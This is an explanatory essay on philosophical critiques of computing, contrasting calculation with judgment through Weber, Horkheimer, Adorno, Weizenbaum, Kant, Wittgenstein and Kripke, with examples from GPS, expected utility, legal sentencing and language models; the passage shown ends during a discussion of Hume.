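# Judgment and calculation: critiques of computing from Horkheimer to Weizenbaum, and their bearing on AI risk

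## Computers, decisions and their critics, 1947 to 1976

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, some philosophers, social theorists and scientists argued that calculating is not judging, and that a society which treats them as the same gives up something it needs. By judgment they meant, roughly, deciding a case that rules do not settle. Several wrote mainly about bureaucracy, industry and war, and said little about computers. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, applied the argument to computers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*.

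Suppose a judge sentences a man to three years in prison for burglary. A clerk then types the facts of the case into a program that holds the criminal statutes and the court's earlier sentences, and the program prints the same sentence. Some people see no difference that matters, because the man serves the same term either way, and the program is cheaper and is not prejudiced by a defendant's manner in court. Others reply that the judge did something the program did not, or that nobody should leave sentencing to a program, whatever it prints.

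The case is invented, but lawyers of the period took the question seriously. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) imagined a machine that held all the statutes and precedents of a jurisdiction and decided every dispute from them. He asked, "Is human judgment just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion, or bias?" A judge may favour deferential litigants without knowing it, and D'Amato doubted that anyone would want to keep that bias. Even so, he thought criminal trials the worst place to start, because juries sometimes acquit a defendant against the letter of the law, and a machine that must follow the law could never offer that safeguard. He preferred to begin with questions of procedure and jurisdiction, where a mistake would do less harm.

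Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach "correct" judicial decisions in some cases, but he objected to the grounds on which they would reach them. David M. Berry quotes the passage in *Judging Computation* (2024).

### What a computer does

A digital computer stores symbols, in practice long strings of ones and zeros, and changes them step by step according to rules. The contents of its memory at any moment are its state, and the next instruction determines the next state. The symbols may stand for numbers, letters, chess positions or the facts of a burglary, and the machine operates in the same way on all of them. In this dispute, therefore, "calculation" covers much more than arithmetic.

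An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that a person or machine can carry them out without guessing what their author meant. Long division is one example. Another is this toy procedure for sentencing burglars: start with two years, add one year if the defendant has an earlier conviction, and subtract six months if he pleaded guilty. A defendant with an earlier conviction who pleaded not guilty gets three years. The instructions don't specify whether a conviction for a theft at age fifteen, three decades ago, should count, so the machine adds the year if the clerk enters it.

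Some questions cannot be answered by any algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem: no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, pointed out that this limit seems to apply to people too, so it does not seem to prove that machines fall short of human judgment. He added that a computer would probably do better than a person at guessing which complicated programs stop.

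Some problems were too large for a computer to solve by searching every possibility. Moor cites an estimate by Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, that a complete search of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A very fast machine would need 10²¹ centuries to finish it. To handle such problems, programmers had to give computers heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work.

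### Means–ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon made the best-known attempt to build general heuristics into a machine, the General Problem Solver (GPS), and described it in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). They had asked college students to think aloud while working on logic problems. They designed GPS to follow the steps the students reported, so it was a theory of human thinking as well as a program.

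The General Problem Solver (GPS) works on any problem that a programmer can describe in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The program's main heuristic is means–ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot yet use the operator, it sets a smaller goal of making the operator usable. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

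A small logic problem, using rules from the same paper, illustrates the procedure. The program starts with "if not P, then Q" and has to reach "Q or P".

1. GPS compares the two statements and finds that they differ in their connective ("if–then" against "or") and in the order of their parts. Its list of differences ranks the connective as more important, so it deals with that first.
2. A table links each kind of difference to the rules that affect it. One rule for connectives turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B".
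3. The rule yields "not not P, or Q". The two negatives cancel, which leaves "P or Q".
4. A fresh comparison finds only the difference in order. The table points to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", and the result is "Q or P". No difference remains, so the program stops.

The programmers supplied the goal, the rules, the table and the ranking. GPS checks whether a subgoal is worth attempting before it starts work, but it does not evaluate whether the original goal is worth having. Several of the critics had already attacked a whole way of thinking on this ground. Horkheimer called it instrumental reason, meaning the search for efficient means to unexamined ends.

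GPS was disappointing as engineering. *Problems with GPS*, a University of Texas at Austin course note, lists the reasons. The program could handle only small problems because it had to store a complete description of the world at each step. The difference between the current state and the goal can also be a poor guide, since a player can know what checkmate looks like without knowing how to open. And people often want several things together, such as to climb Mount Everest and to come back alive. Means–ends analysis, the idea behind GPS, outlasted the program. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave its Turing Award to Newell and Simon (1976), the citation listed it among their contributions.

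### Expected utility

The rules of logic always do what the table says they do. Most actions are less dependable, and decision theorists deal with that by computing an expected utility: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action with two outcomes,

EU = (p₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × u₂),

where p is the probability of an outcome and u its value, or utility.

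Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant has a 90% chance of returning to court and a 10% chance of missing the hearing. The judge assigns a value of 10 to a release that goes well and −50 to one that ends in a missed hearing. The expected utility of release is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 9 − 5 = 4. If detention has a value of 0, release is the better choice. A sterner judge might assign −100 to a missed hearing. The expected utility of release would then be 9 − 10 = −1, and detention would be the better choice, even though the defendant's chance of returning is the same.

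Court records can supply the 90%, but they cannot supply the −50 in the same way. An economist may try to infer from a judge's past rulings what figure that judge seems to use, but this describes one person's weighting and does not show that it is right. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of algorithms beside judges, reports an analysis by Rambachan (2024) of decisions of this kind. Replacing judges with a statistical model only where they make systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing them in every case also improved results depended on assumptions about policy preferences, that is, about the utilities.

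### Written rules and trained systems

Like GPS and the toy sentencing procedure, MYCIN followed rules that somebody had written down. This medical program of the 1970s recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It had just over 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion, and could show a doctor on request which ones it had used to reach a recommendation. Moor reports that in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

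Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, scored each board position with a formula that weighted various features of the position, and it changed the weights as it played, sometimes against itself. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. The program had arrived at the weights it used in that game through practice, following a procedure Samuel had written for changing them.

The computer judge that D'Amato imagined would also have drawn its numbers from examples. Researchers would enter the facts of thousands of past cases, perhaps fifty facts for each, and mark each case +1 if the plaintiff had won and −1 if the defendant had. Multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit past results, would then be used to score new cases. A score near 1 would mean that the law supported the plaintiff almost entirely. D'Amato suggested that a higher court might review cases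 scoring between −0.05 and 0.05. People would still have to choose which facts to enter. He wanted them to leave out the parties' names, in case names of a certain length happened to correlate with winning.

A language model takes this approach much further. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical operations with adjustable weights, often many billions of them. Given the words "The court sentenced him to three", the network computes a probability for every word that might come next, which is high for "years", lower for "months" and close to zero for most other words. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Nobody enters rules about grammar or burglary, so whatever grasp the finished model has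 of either is in its weights.

Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using examples of good answers and scores for its own attempts. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a system of this sort that predicts legal sentences. One language model picks out the factors in a case that bear on the sentence, and another rates the result. The rating serves as a reward. Three legal experts scored 200 cases to check the ratings. The best rating model came closest to the experts' level of agreement with one another.

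A system trained on human decisions can outperform the people who made them. *Man and machine* also reports a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which defendants judges would release. The model did better than those judges at reducing crime, measured mainly by missed court dates. The review attributes this to judges giving too much weight to striking details and reacting to noise.

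A doctor could read the rule behind an answer from MYCIN, but a developer cannot find such a rule by inspecting a language model. The reasons a model gives are output from the same process as its answer and may not describe that process accurately. The older objections to judging by explicit rules therefore do not apply unchanged to language models. Objections to calculation itself still apply, because a trained network produces its answers through a long series of multiplications and additions by a fixed mechanism, usually with a random draw among the likely next words.

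### The critics and their claims

None of the critics had language models in view. Their main works on the subject, by date:

- **1947:** Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers of the Frankfurt School, argued in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that reason had shrunk into an instrument of control.
- **1956:** Günther Anders, a German philosopher, described in *The Obsolescence of Man* how people come to feel inferior to the machines they make.
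- **1960:** Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" that a fast machine may carry out the wrong purpose before anyone can stop it.
- **1964:** Herbert Marcuse, also of the Frankfurt School, treated technical rationality as a form of political domination in *One-Dimensional Man*.
- **1968:** Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the school, objected in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" to governments that turn public questions into technical ones.
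- **1971:** Hannah Arendt, a political theorist, charged in "Lying in Politics" that the American planners of the Vietnam War had calculated where they should have judged.
- **1972:** Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that intelligent behaviour rests on capacities which nobody can program.
- **1976:** Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers ought not to have tasks that demand wisdom.

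These critics did not form a school, though Berry finds that Weizenbaum drew on Horkheimer, Anders, Arendt and Dreyfus, among others.

Between them, these authors make three claims that readers often confuse: that machines *cannot* judge, now or ever; that present machines *do not* judge; and that people *ought not* to give machines the task, even if machines could do it. A matching three-year sentence for the burglar is only weak evidence against the first two claims, since a lucky guess or the toy procedure would match too. It is no evidence against the third, which allows that the sentence may be correct.

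Even John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, confused the question of what computers can do with the question of what they should do. In his review of Weizenbaum's book, he took one of its main points to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said so. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He did accept that he had argued there are things computers should not be programmed to do.

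Some of the difficulty in interpreting Weizenbaum comes from his own wording. In the passage that Berry quotes, he makes two different arguments. The first is that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on bases that people should refuse to accept. The second is that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, so tasks that call for wisdom should stay with people for now. The first argument would apply however good computers became, but the second depends on their present limits and would no longer hold if a computer were wise enough.

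## What calculation is and what judgment is

Whether a computer could be wise depends on what wisdom adds to calculation. Philosophers disagreed about this long before computers existed, and some thought wisdom added very little.

### Reasoning as reckoning

In the chapter "Of Reason and Science" of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined reason as "reckoning", or adding and subtracting. He thought people did this with words as well as numbers. A logician adds two names to make a statement and two statements to make an argument, and a lawyer adds laws to facts to find what is right. For example, adding the law that burglars go to prison to the fact that this man is a burglar gives the conclusion that this man goes to prison.

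Hobbes accepted that reckoning would not settle every dispute. Even skilled accountants make mistakes, and a total is not right merely because many people have approved it. Two parties who dispute an account must therefore agree on an arbitrator and accept the ruling. Otherwise they will come to blows or never settle the matter. Hobbes also saw a use for prudence, which comes from experience. He ranked it below science, but he thought people who had no certain science to follow were foolish to give up their "natural judgment" for general maxims from books.

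Gottfried Leibniz, a German philosopher of the next generation, hoped to do without the arbitrator by creating an artificial language. Every simple concept would have a number, and every compound concept would have the product of its parts' numbers. In a sketch of 1679 he gave "animal" the number 2 and "rational" the number 3, so that "man", a rational animal, was 6. "Man is an animal" is then true because 2 divides 6. Once the language was complete, two philosophers who disagreed could sit down and say "let us calculate", but Leibniz never completed it. The division is easy, but somebody first has to decide that a human being is a rational animal, or which simple concepts make up "theft".

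Calculation means reaching a result by steps determined by fixed rules or a fixed mechanism, regardless of what the symbols stand for. Leibniz's division is a clear example. Language models also calculate in this sense, even when they draw words at random, because a fixed mechanism sets the probability of each word.

Calculation in this sense does not exclude judgment, which is deciding cases that rules do not settle. The same act can be both, because "calculation" refers to how a result is produced and "judgment" to the kind of case being decided. If the brain is a fixed mechanism, a human judge who decides a case that the statutes leave open is both calculating and judging. The definitions alone therefore do not show that machines cannot judge.

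### Practical wisdom

Aristotle's word for good judgment was phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he described it as the ability to work out well what to do in a particular situation for the sake of a good life. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but are not wise in this way, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to gain.

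Aristotle thought that any law, because it is worded generally, will handle some cases badly. In those cases, he said, a good judge decides as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone.

Aristotle also separated practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has chosen. A clever person with bad aims is dangerous, not wise. But he also wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Readers still dispute how the two remarks fit together. One answer is that a wise doctor has to work out what would count as healing for a particular patient, such as a ninety-year-old who is tired of operations.

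### Four senses of judgment

Later writers use the word "judgment" for several different things that Aristotle's wise person does. An argument about one of them often doesn't hold for another, so each needs its own test case.

The standard example of applying a rule to a case comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy car is one. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where an official has to make a decision that the rule does not determine.

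A programmer could remove the doubt by building a gate that stays shut to anything more than 70 centimetres wide. It would keep out cars and let in most bicycles, but it would also keep out a pushchair for twins, a case the programmer settled without thinking of it. Hart's American critic Lon Fuller asked about a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so if the case is still doubtful, the doubt must come from what the rule is for. Even Hart's core therefore depends on some grasp of the rule's purpose.

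**Weighing goods that share no unit.** Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. It is tempting to conclude that the careers are equally good. If they were, however, any improvement to one of them would make it the better choice. Suppose the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary. The better-paid legal career is better than the original one, but it still does not seem better than music, so the careers were not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this small-improvement argument:

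1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

A single utility scale cannot represent this. If the legal career has a utility of 100, music must also have 100, because any other number would make it better or worse. The extra pay raises the legal career to, say, 101, which ranks it above music and contradicts line 3. Giving music 102 would avoid that, but it would make music better than the original legal career, which contradicts line 1. A smaller raise does not help, because 100.001 is also more than 100.

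A computer can easily represent the case by keeping two scores for each career, one for money and one for artistic satisfaction. Suppose law scores (80, 20), better-paid law (81, 20) and music (30, 70), and the program ranks one career above another only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on at least one. Better-paid law then ranks above law, but neither ranks above or below music. The program cannot choose between law and music from these scores alone. It would need an exchange rate between money and artistic satisfaction, and a fixed rate would put the careers back on a single scale.

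Some philosophers think that one career is better and the person doesn't know enough to tell which. If they are right, a better-informed adviser or machine could rank the careers. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting hairs does not settle whether a borderline man is bald. On this view, the first career is better than the second, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have offered many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's main argument depends on.

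In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) accepts that neither career is better than the other and that they aren't equal, but denies that this makes them impossible to compare. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from that one up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that Mozart could be compared with one sculptor in the line but not with the next, who is only slightly better. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared.

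The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. If so, it is hard to see what mistake a person would make by tossing a coin to choose between law and music, or what mistake a program would make by picking at random. The small-improvement argument is a good reason to distrust a single scale, but it does not show that choosing without one takes an ability that machines lack.

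Judgment includes appraising ends. Suppose a health ministry tells hospital managers to shorten the average patient's stay. A manager can calculate which wards to reorganise and how many beds this will free. Appraising the end means asking whether shorter stays are worth having, including for patients who live alone. The General Problem Solver had no such step, since its programmers supplied the goal.

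One could fairly object that the manager is still only calculating, with health as the goal and shorter stays as a means to it. That leaves open whether reason can assess a final goal, one that is not a means to anything else. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought it could not, because final goals rest only on desires, which reasoning cannot criticise. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how reason can assess a goal without appealing to another one.

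**Answering for the decision.** A parole board releases a prisoner, who then injures someone. At the inquiry, the members have to say why they released him, and they may lose their posts. Suppose instead that the board had released everyone whom a program gave a risk score below 4. The release may have been just as sound, but a member who tells the inquiry that the score was 3 still has to justify the procedure.

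Answering for a decision depends more on a person's position in relation to other people than on skill. A minister can resign over a mistake made by an official they have never met. A machine might therefore apply rules and weigh competing goods better than any parole board and still be unable to answer for the result, because nobody could sensibly blame or dismiss it.

### Kant's regress of rules

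Hart thought that a rule settles its clear cases and needs help only with the doubtful ones. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), had argued that applying any rule to any case takes judgment. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A rule is general. It covers many cases and does not list them.
2. To apply a rule, a person must therefore decide whether the case at hand falls under it.
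3. Suppose that this decision always needs a rule of its own.
4. The further rule is general too, so by line 2 applying it takes another decision, which by line 3 needs another rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then finish applying any rule. But people do apply rules, so line 3 is false, and at some point a person decides without a rule.

Kant called this ability judgment. Nicholas Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, illustrates its absence with a doctor who knows what typhoid is but cannot recognise it in a patient, and a lawyer who understands the difference between homicide and manslaughter but cannot tell which the defendant committed. More rules would not help either one. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent people can practise but not teach, though working through examples sharpens it.

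Kant later distinguished two uses of judgment. In determining judgment, a person already has the concept and places the case under it, as when someone who knows what a tree is points to one. In reflecting judgment, the person has only the case and must look for a concept, like a child who sees a tree for the first time. Arendt built her account of political judgment on the reflecting kind. Deciding how to act does not fit easily into either kind, because the act does not exist yet. A person who accepts a duty to help others still has to settle whom to help and how much. The philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore treats practical judgment as a third kind, while Dunn argues that it is a form of determining judgment in which reflection plays a large part.

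A rule-governed machine can get started despite the regress argument. At the park gate, two beams of light cross the entrance 70 centimetres apart, and an object wide enough to break both cuts the current to the motor. The gate needs no second rule for deciding whether the pushchair is too wide, because its builder arranged the parts so that wide objects keep it shut. A computer ends the regress in the same way. When it reaches an instruction to compare two numbers, its circuits compare them without looking up a further instruction on how to read the first instruction.

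People may end the regress in a similar way. Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what connects a signpost with walking where it points. Part of his answer was that people are trained to react to signposts in a certain way. When they run out of reasons for what they do, they can only say, "This is simply what I do."

Kant's argument therefore shows that something other than a rule must end the regress. Both human training and a circuit fit that description, so the argument alone does not distinguish people from machines.

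### Stopping and stopping correctly

Wittgenstein did not think that training was the whole answer. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2 and makes no mistakes up to 1000. Beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He avoids the regress, because he stops asking for rules and acts without hesitation, but he still gets the series wrong. *Philosophical Investigations* adds that believing one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

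The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the correct answer is 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum the person has ever done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the facts one might cite against the sceptic and Kripke's reasons for rejecting them. Citing a rule in the person's mind doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. Citing a disposition to give the right sums doesn't help either, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for those numbers.

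Kripke also rejected the reply that the person contains something like an adding machine. Suppose an eight-digit pocket calculator receives 99,999,999 + 1 and displays 0. Its owner says it has made an error. But its circuits fit another operation equally well, one that matches addition up to eight digits and gives 0 here, and by that standard the calculator worked perfectly. The 0 is an error because people made the device to add. Wittgenstein had similarly observed that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. Sébastien Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, reads the passage as an attack on the idea that a rule already contains all its future applications.

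Critics of computers can use this argument to say that a machine merely produces outputs, while a person can get things right or wrong. But the argument also covers ordinary computation, which is more than most of these critics want. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012), whose title suggests this wider conclusion, presents Kripke's reasoning as a refutation of functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a computing machine. If a machine cannot judge whether a pushchair is a vehicle because it has no standard of its own, then a calculator cannot follow the rule for addition either. The definition of calculation given earlier avoids this problem by requiring only that a fixed mechanism determine the steps.

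The argument also raises a difficulty about people, because their training is a cause of what they do, and Wittgenstein said of the signpost that a cause does not explain what following it consists in. He looked to custom for the rest of the explanation, and said that a person follows a signpost only where signposts are in regular use. On this account, human beings differ from the park gate because they take part in a shared practice. They correct the pupil who writes 1004, and they accept correction themselves. Wittgenstein's argument does not settle whether a machine could take part in such a practice.

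Philosophers also disagree about how much correctness involves. Kripke held that what people mean by a word bears on how they ought to use it. Others reply that the meaning of "plus" makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57 and 5 incorrect, but that no "ought" follows from this. If they are right, correctness involves less that a machine could lack.

### Which sense each critic relies on

Dreyfus mainly treats calculation as the application of rules. He argues that people use skills they cannot fully put into words to see what a situation requires, so nobody can write those skills into a program. This is a claim about what machines cannot do, and a machine that acquired the skills without written rules would cast doubt on it.

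Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse are concerned with ends. They complain that a society can keep improving its means while it loses the habit of asking what they are for. Faster or more accurate calculation does nothing to fix this. Wiener was also concerned with ends when he warned about machines that carry out the wrong purpose, though he worried more about people stating their purposes badly. Habermas adds that citizens, not experts, should appraise ends through public discussion.

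Arendt's charge against the planners of the Vietnam War concerns judgment both as weighing and as attention to the particular case. On weighing, she objected that they put numbers on things that she thought had no common measure. Anders comes closest to treating judgment as answering for a decision. He argued that people who feel inferior to their machines are tempted to hand responsibility over to them.

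Weizenbaum uses "judgment" in more than one sense. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he refuses to call a computer's decision a judgment because it would be "nothing more than a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome. That objection is about how the decision is produced, and it would apply equally to a human brain that worked by fixed steps. His claim that computers ought not to be given certain tasks is about the grounds for a decision and who is responsible for it.

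## Instrumental reason in Weber, Horkheimer and Adorno

Weizenbaum took the idea of instrumental reason from Horkheimer, who developed it partly in reply to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, Weber sorted human action into four types. People act from habit, from emotion, or in one of two rational ways. They act purpose-rationally when they weigh the possible means to a goal, the side effects, and the other goals they would have to give up. They act value-rationally when they do something because it expresses a value such as honour, duty or faith, whatever the consequences. A captain acts purpose-rationally if he stays on a sinking ship to keep the pumps going until the passengers are off, and value-rationally if he stays after they have gone because he believes a captain should not abandon his ship.

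An action can be value-rational even if the value it serves is bad. A fanatic who dies for a vicious cause can be as value-rational as the captain. In "Science as a Vocation", a 1917 lecture in Munich, Weber said that a scholar can tell students what means a goal requires, what else will follow from it, and whether it fits their other convictions, but that the students have to decide for themselves which goal to serve.

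Weber also saw calculation spreading through offices and courts, because bureaucratic rules make decisions predictable. He wrote that people angrily rejected the idea of the modern judge as an automaton that takes in the files and the fee and returns a verdict with reasons. He thought this was perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to it.

### Objective and subjective reason

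Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt until the Nazis closed it in 1933, and then rebuilt it at Columbia University. His 1944 lectures there became *Eclipse of Reason*. *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School* (Schmidt, 2007) reports that Horkheimer's circle hoped his book would be widely read, but it got only a few reviews and was soon forgotten.

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) starts from the ordinary view that reasonable things are useful. He calls the ability behind this view subjective reason, which he says is ultimately "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to match means to a given end. Someone who reasons this way takes the end for granted, or assumes that it serves the survival of a person or a group.

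Objective reason is an older idea, which Horkheimer finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. These philosophers thought that the world had a rational order which included human beings and their aims, and that a life was reasonable to the extent that it fitted this order. They accepted the calculation of means as a small part of reason. On this view, people can reason about whether shorter hospital stays are worth having, and the answer does not depend only on what the ministry or the patients want.

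If subjective reason is all there is, Horkheimer argues, the consequences reach into politics:

1. A person can call an aim reasonable only because it serves some further aim.
2. That person can therefore compare two aims only as means to a third.
3. A final aim serves nothing further, so no reasoning can show that it is better than its opposite.
4. Justice and freedom, as final aims, are in this position. Saying that they are better than injustice and oppression is like saying that red is more beautiful than blue.
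5. Democracy then has nothing to rest on but people's interests, which change with economic conditions.
6. If a powerful group would gain from a dictatorship and could set one up, reason offers no objection, except that the plan might endanger the group's own interests.

An expected utility calculation illustrates instrumental reason. Suppose a group of industrialists gives a coup a 70% chance of success, and assigns a value of 100 to success and −150 to failure. The expected utility is (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × −150) = 70 − 45 = 25, so the coup is worth attempting. At a 50% chance, the expected utility is 50 − 75 = −25, so the calculation counts against the coup, but only because failure is more likely. Harm to the people the new regime would imprison affects the result only if the industrialists care about them.

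Horkheimer had already made the point more bluntly in his 1941 essay *The End of Reason*. He wrote that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks, that they were rational enough to build them, and that other people should be rational enough to give in.

Horkheimer objects in a note that Weber did not believe in any rationality by which people could tell a better end from a worse one. Weber's school distinguished "functional" from "substantial" rationality, in terms much like Horkheimer's own. But if the final choice of ends is always irrational, even "substantial" reason can only bring a person's other decisions into line with that choice, so it is functional too. Horkheimer respected what Weber and his followers had written about bureaucracy, but he thought Weber's pessimism had helped lead philosophers to give up on saying what human beings should aim at.

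That is a fair account of Weber's view, though he would have denied it was a fault. He thought a professor who announced the right ends from the lectern was claiming to know something no scholar could prove.

### Calculation and mastery

Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* with Adorno in California during the war. A limited typescript edition circulated in 1944, and the book followed in 1947. They use "enlightenment" for any advance of thought that aims to free people from fear and make them masters of the world, not just for the eighteenth-century movement. They find it as early as Homer.

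In the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that enlightened people come to distrust whatever they cannot calculate or use. Numbers make unlike things comparable. For example, a market prices both a week of nursing and a crate of artillery shells, and a court punishes a burglary with a number of years in prison. They object that this leaves out the differences between the things, and that people then treat whatever has no number as an illusion. This extends the difficulty about careers in law and music from the previous section to a whole society.

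Horkheimer and Adorno's link between calculation and usefulness is weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* explains, they equate formal reasoning with the drive to make nature calculable, and then treat "calculable" as if it meant "useful". But mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone had much use for them, and a nurse's tact is useful although nobody can measure it.

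Horkheimer and Adorno also connect calculation with domination. They write that a scientist knows things to the extent that he can make them, as a dictator knows people to the extent that he can manipulate them. They think that control over nature leads to control over other people and over one's own desires. They illustrate this with Odysseus, who has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely. The rowers never hear the song, and Odysseus cannot act on what he hears. For Horkheimer and Adorno, the rowers resemble factory workers, and Odysseus resembles an owner who has had to master himself in order to command others. The story illustrates, but does not prove, their claim that domination also harms the master.

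Horkheimer and Adorno made a brief claim about machines before most people had heard of electronic computers. They argue that thought has become an automatic process that imitates the machine it produced, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine." In their account, a machine can take over only after people have narrowed their own thinking to fixed procedures. Their complaint is that people who think mechanically have already stopped judging, so they do not need to show that a machine could judge.

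Algebra is one of their examples. A pupil who writes *x* for an unknown quantity can treat it as something familiar before finding its value, and can solve the equation by rote. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the British mathematician Alfred North Whitehead praised such methods, saying that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Horkheimer accepted in *Eclipse of Reason* that industry could not expand without mechanical reasoning, and objected only when it became people's characteristic way of thinking.

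Horkheimer also thought that if people used reason only to calculate, it would get worse even at that. He compared it to a razor blade sharpened so often that it is too thin for any job. This forecast was wrong about calculation, since people with computers now calculate far better than anyone could in 1947. It may still be true of a person who never practises any other kind of thinking, but Horkheimer offers little evidence for that.

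### The history and the philosophy

Horkheimer makes a historical claim and a philosophical one. The historical claim is that Europeans once thought reason could judge ends and gradually came to see it as a tool. The philosophical claim is that reason can judge ends, so the modern view is mistaken. Readers who accept one claim may easily accept the other with it, but neither establishes the other. People may have stopped believing that reason could judge ends and been right to stop, as they were right to stop believing in witches. It may also be that reason can judge ends but people in every century have been bad at using it to do so.

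Horkheimer's evidence for the historical claim comes mostly from philosophers. He quotes Locke and Russell, but relies on his own impressions for the ordinary person's idea of reason. He also admits that reason "has never really directed social reality", so he is describing a change in what people thought reason could do, not a fall from a wiser age. It is also unclear when the change happened. In *Eclipse of Reason* he places it in the last few centuries, though he says that both kinds of reason existed from the start. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* he and Adorno trace the trouble back to the ancient world. Later philosophers did not all follow the trend. *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls, argued for particular principles of justice over several hundred pages and was widely read.

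The argument about dictatorship cannot establish the philosophical claim either. It shows what follows if reason deals only with means, but that premise could be true even if a reader hates the conclusion.

### The Humean reply

A follower of David Hume can accept most of the argument about dictatorship and still deny that anything has been lost. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is the slave of the passions, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right that final goals rest only on desires, reason could never judge them, and the philosophers who thought otherwise misunderstood what they were doing.

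On this view, people can still reason about much of politics. Hume accepted that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if it leads someone to choose means that will not work. A man who supports a dictator because he thinks a minority has poisoned the wells can find out that nobody poisoned them. Being unable to deduce that cruelty is wrong also does not make people detest it any less.

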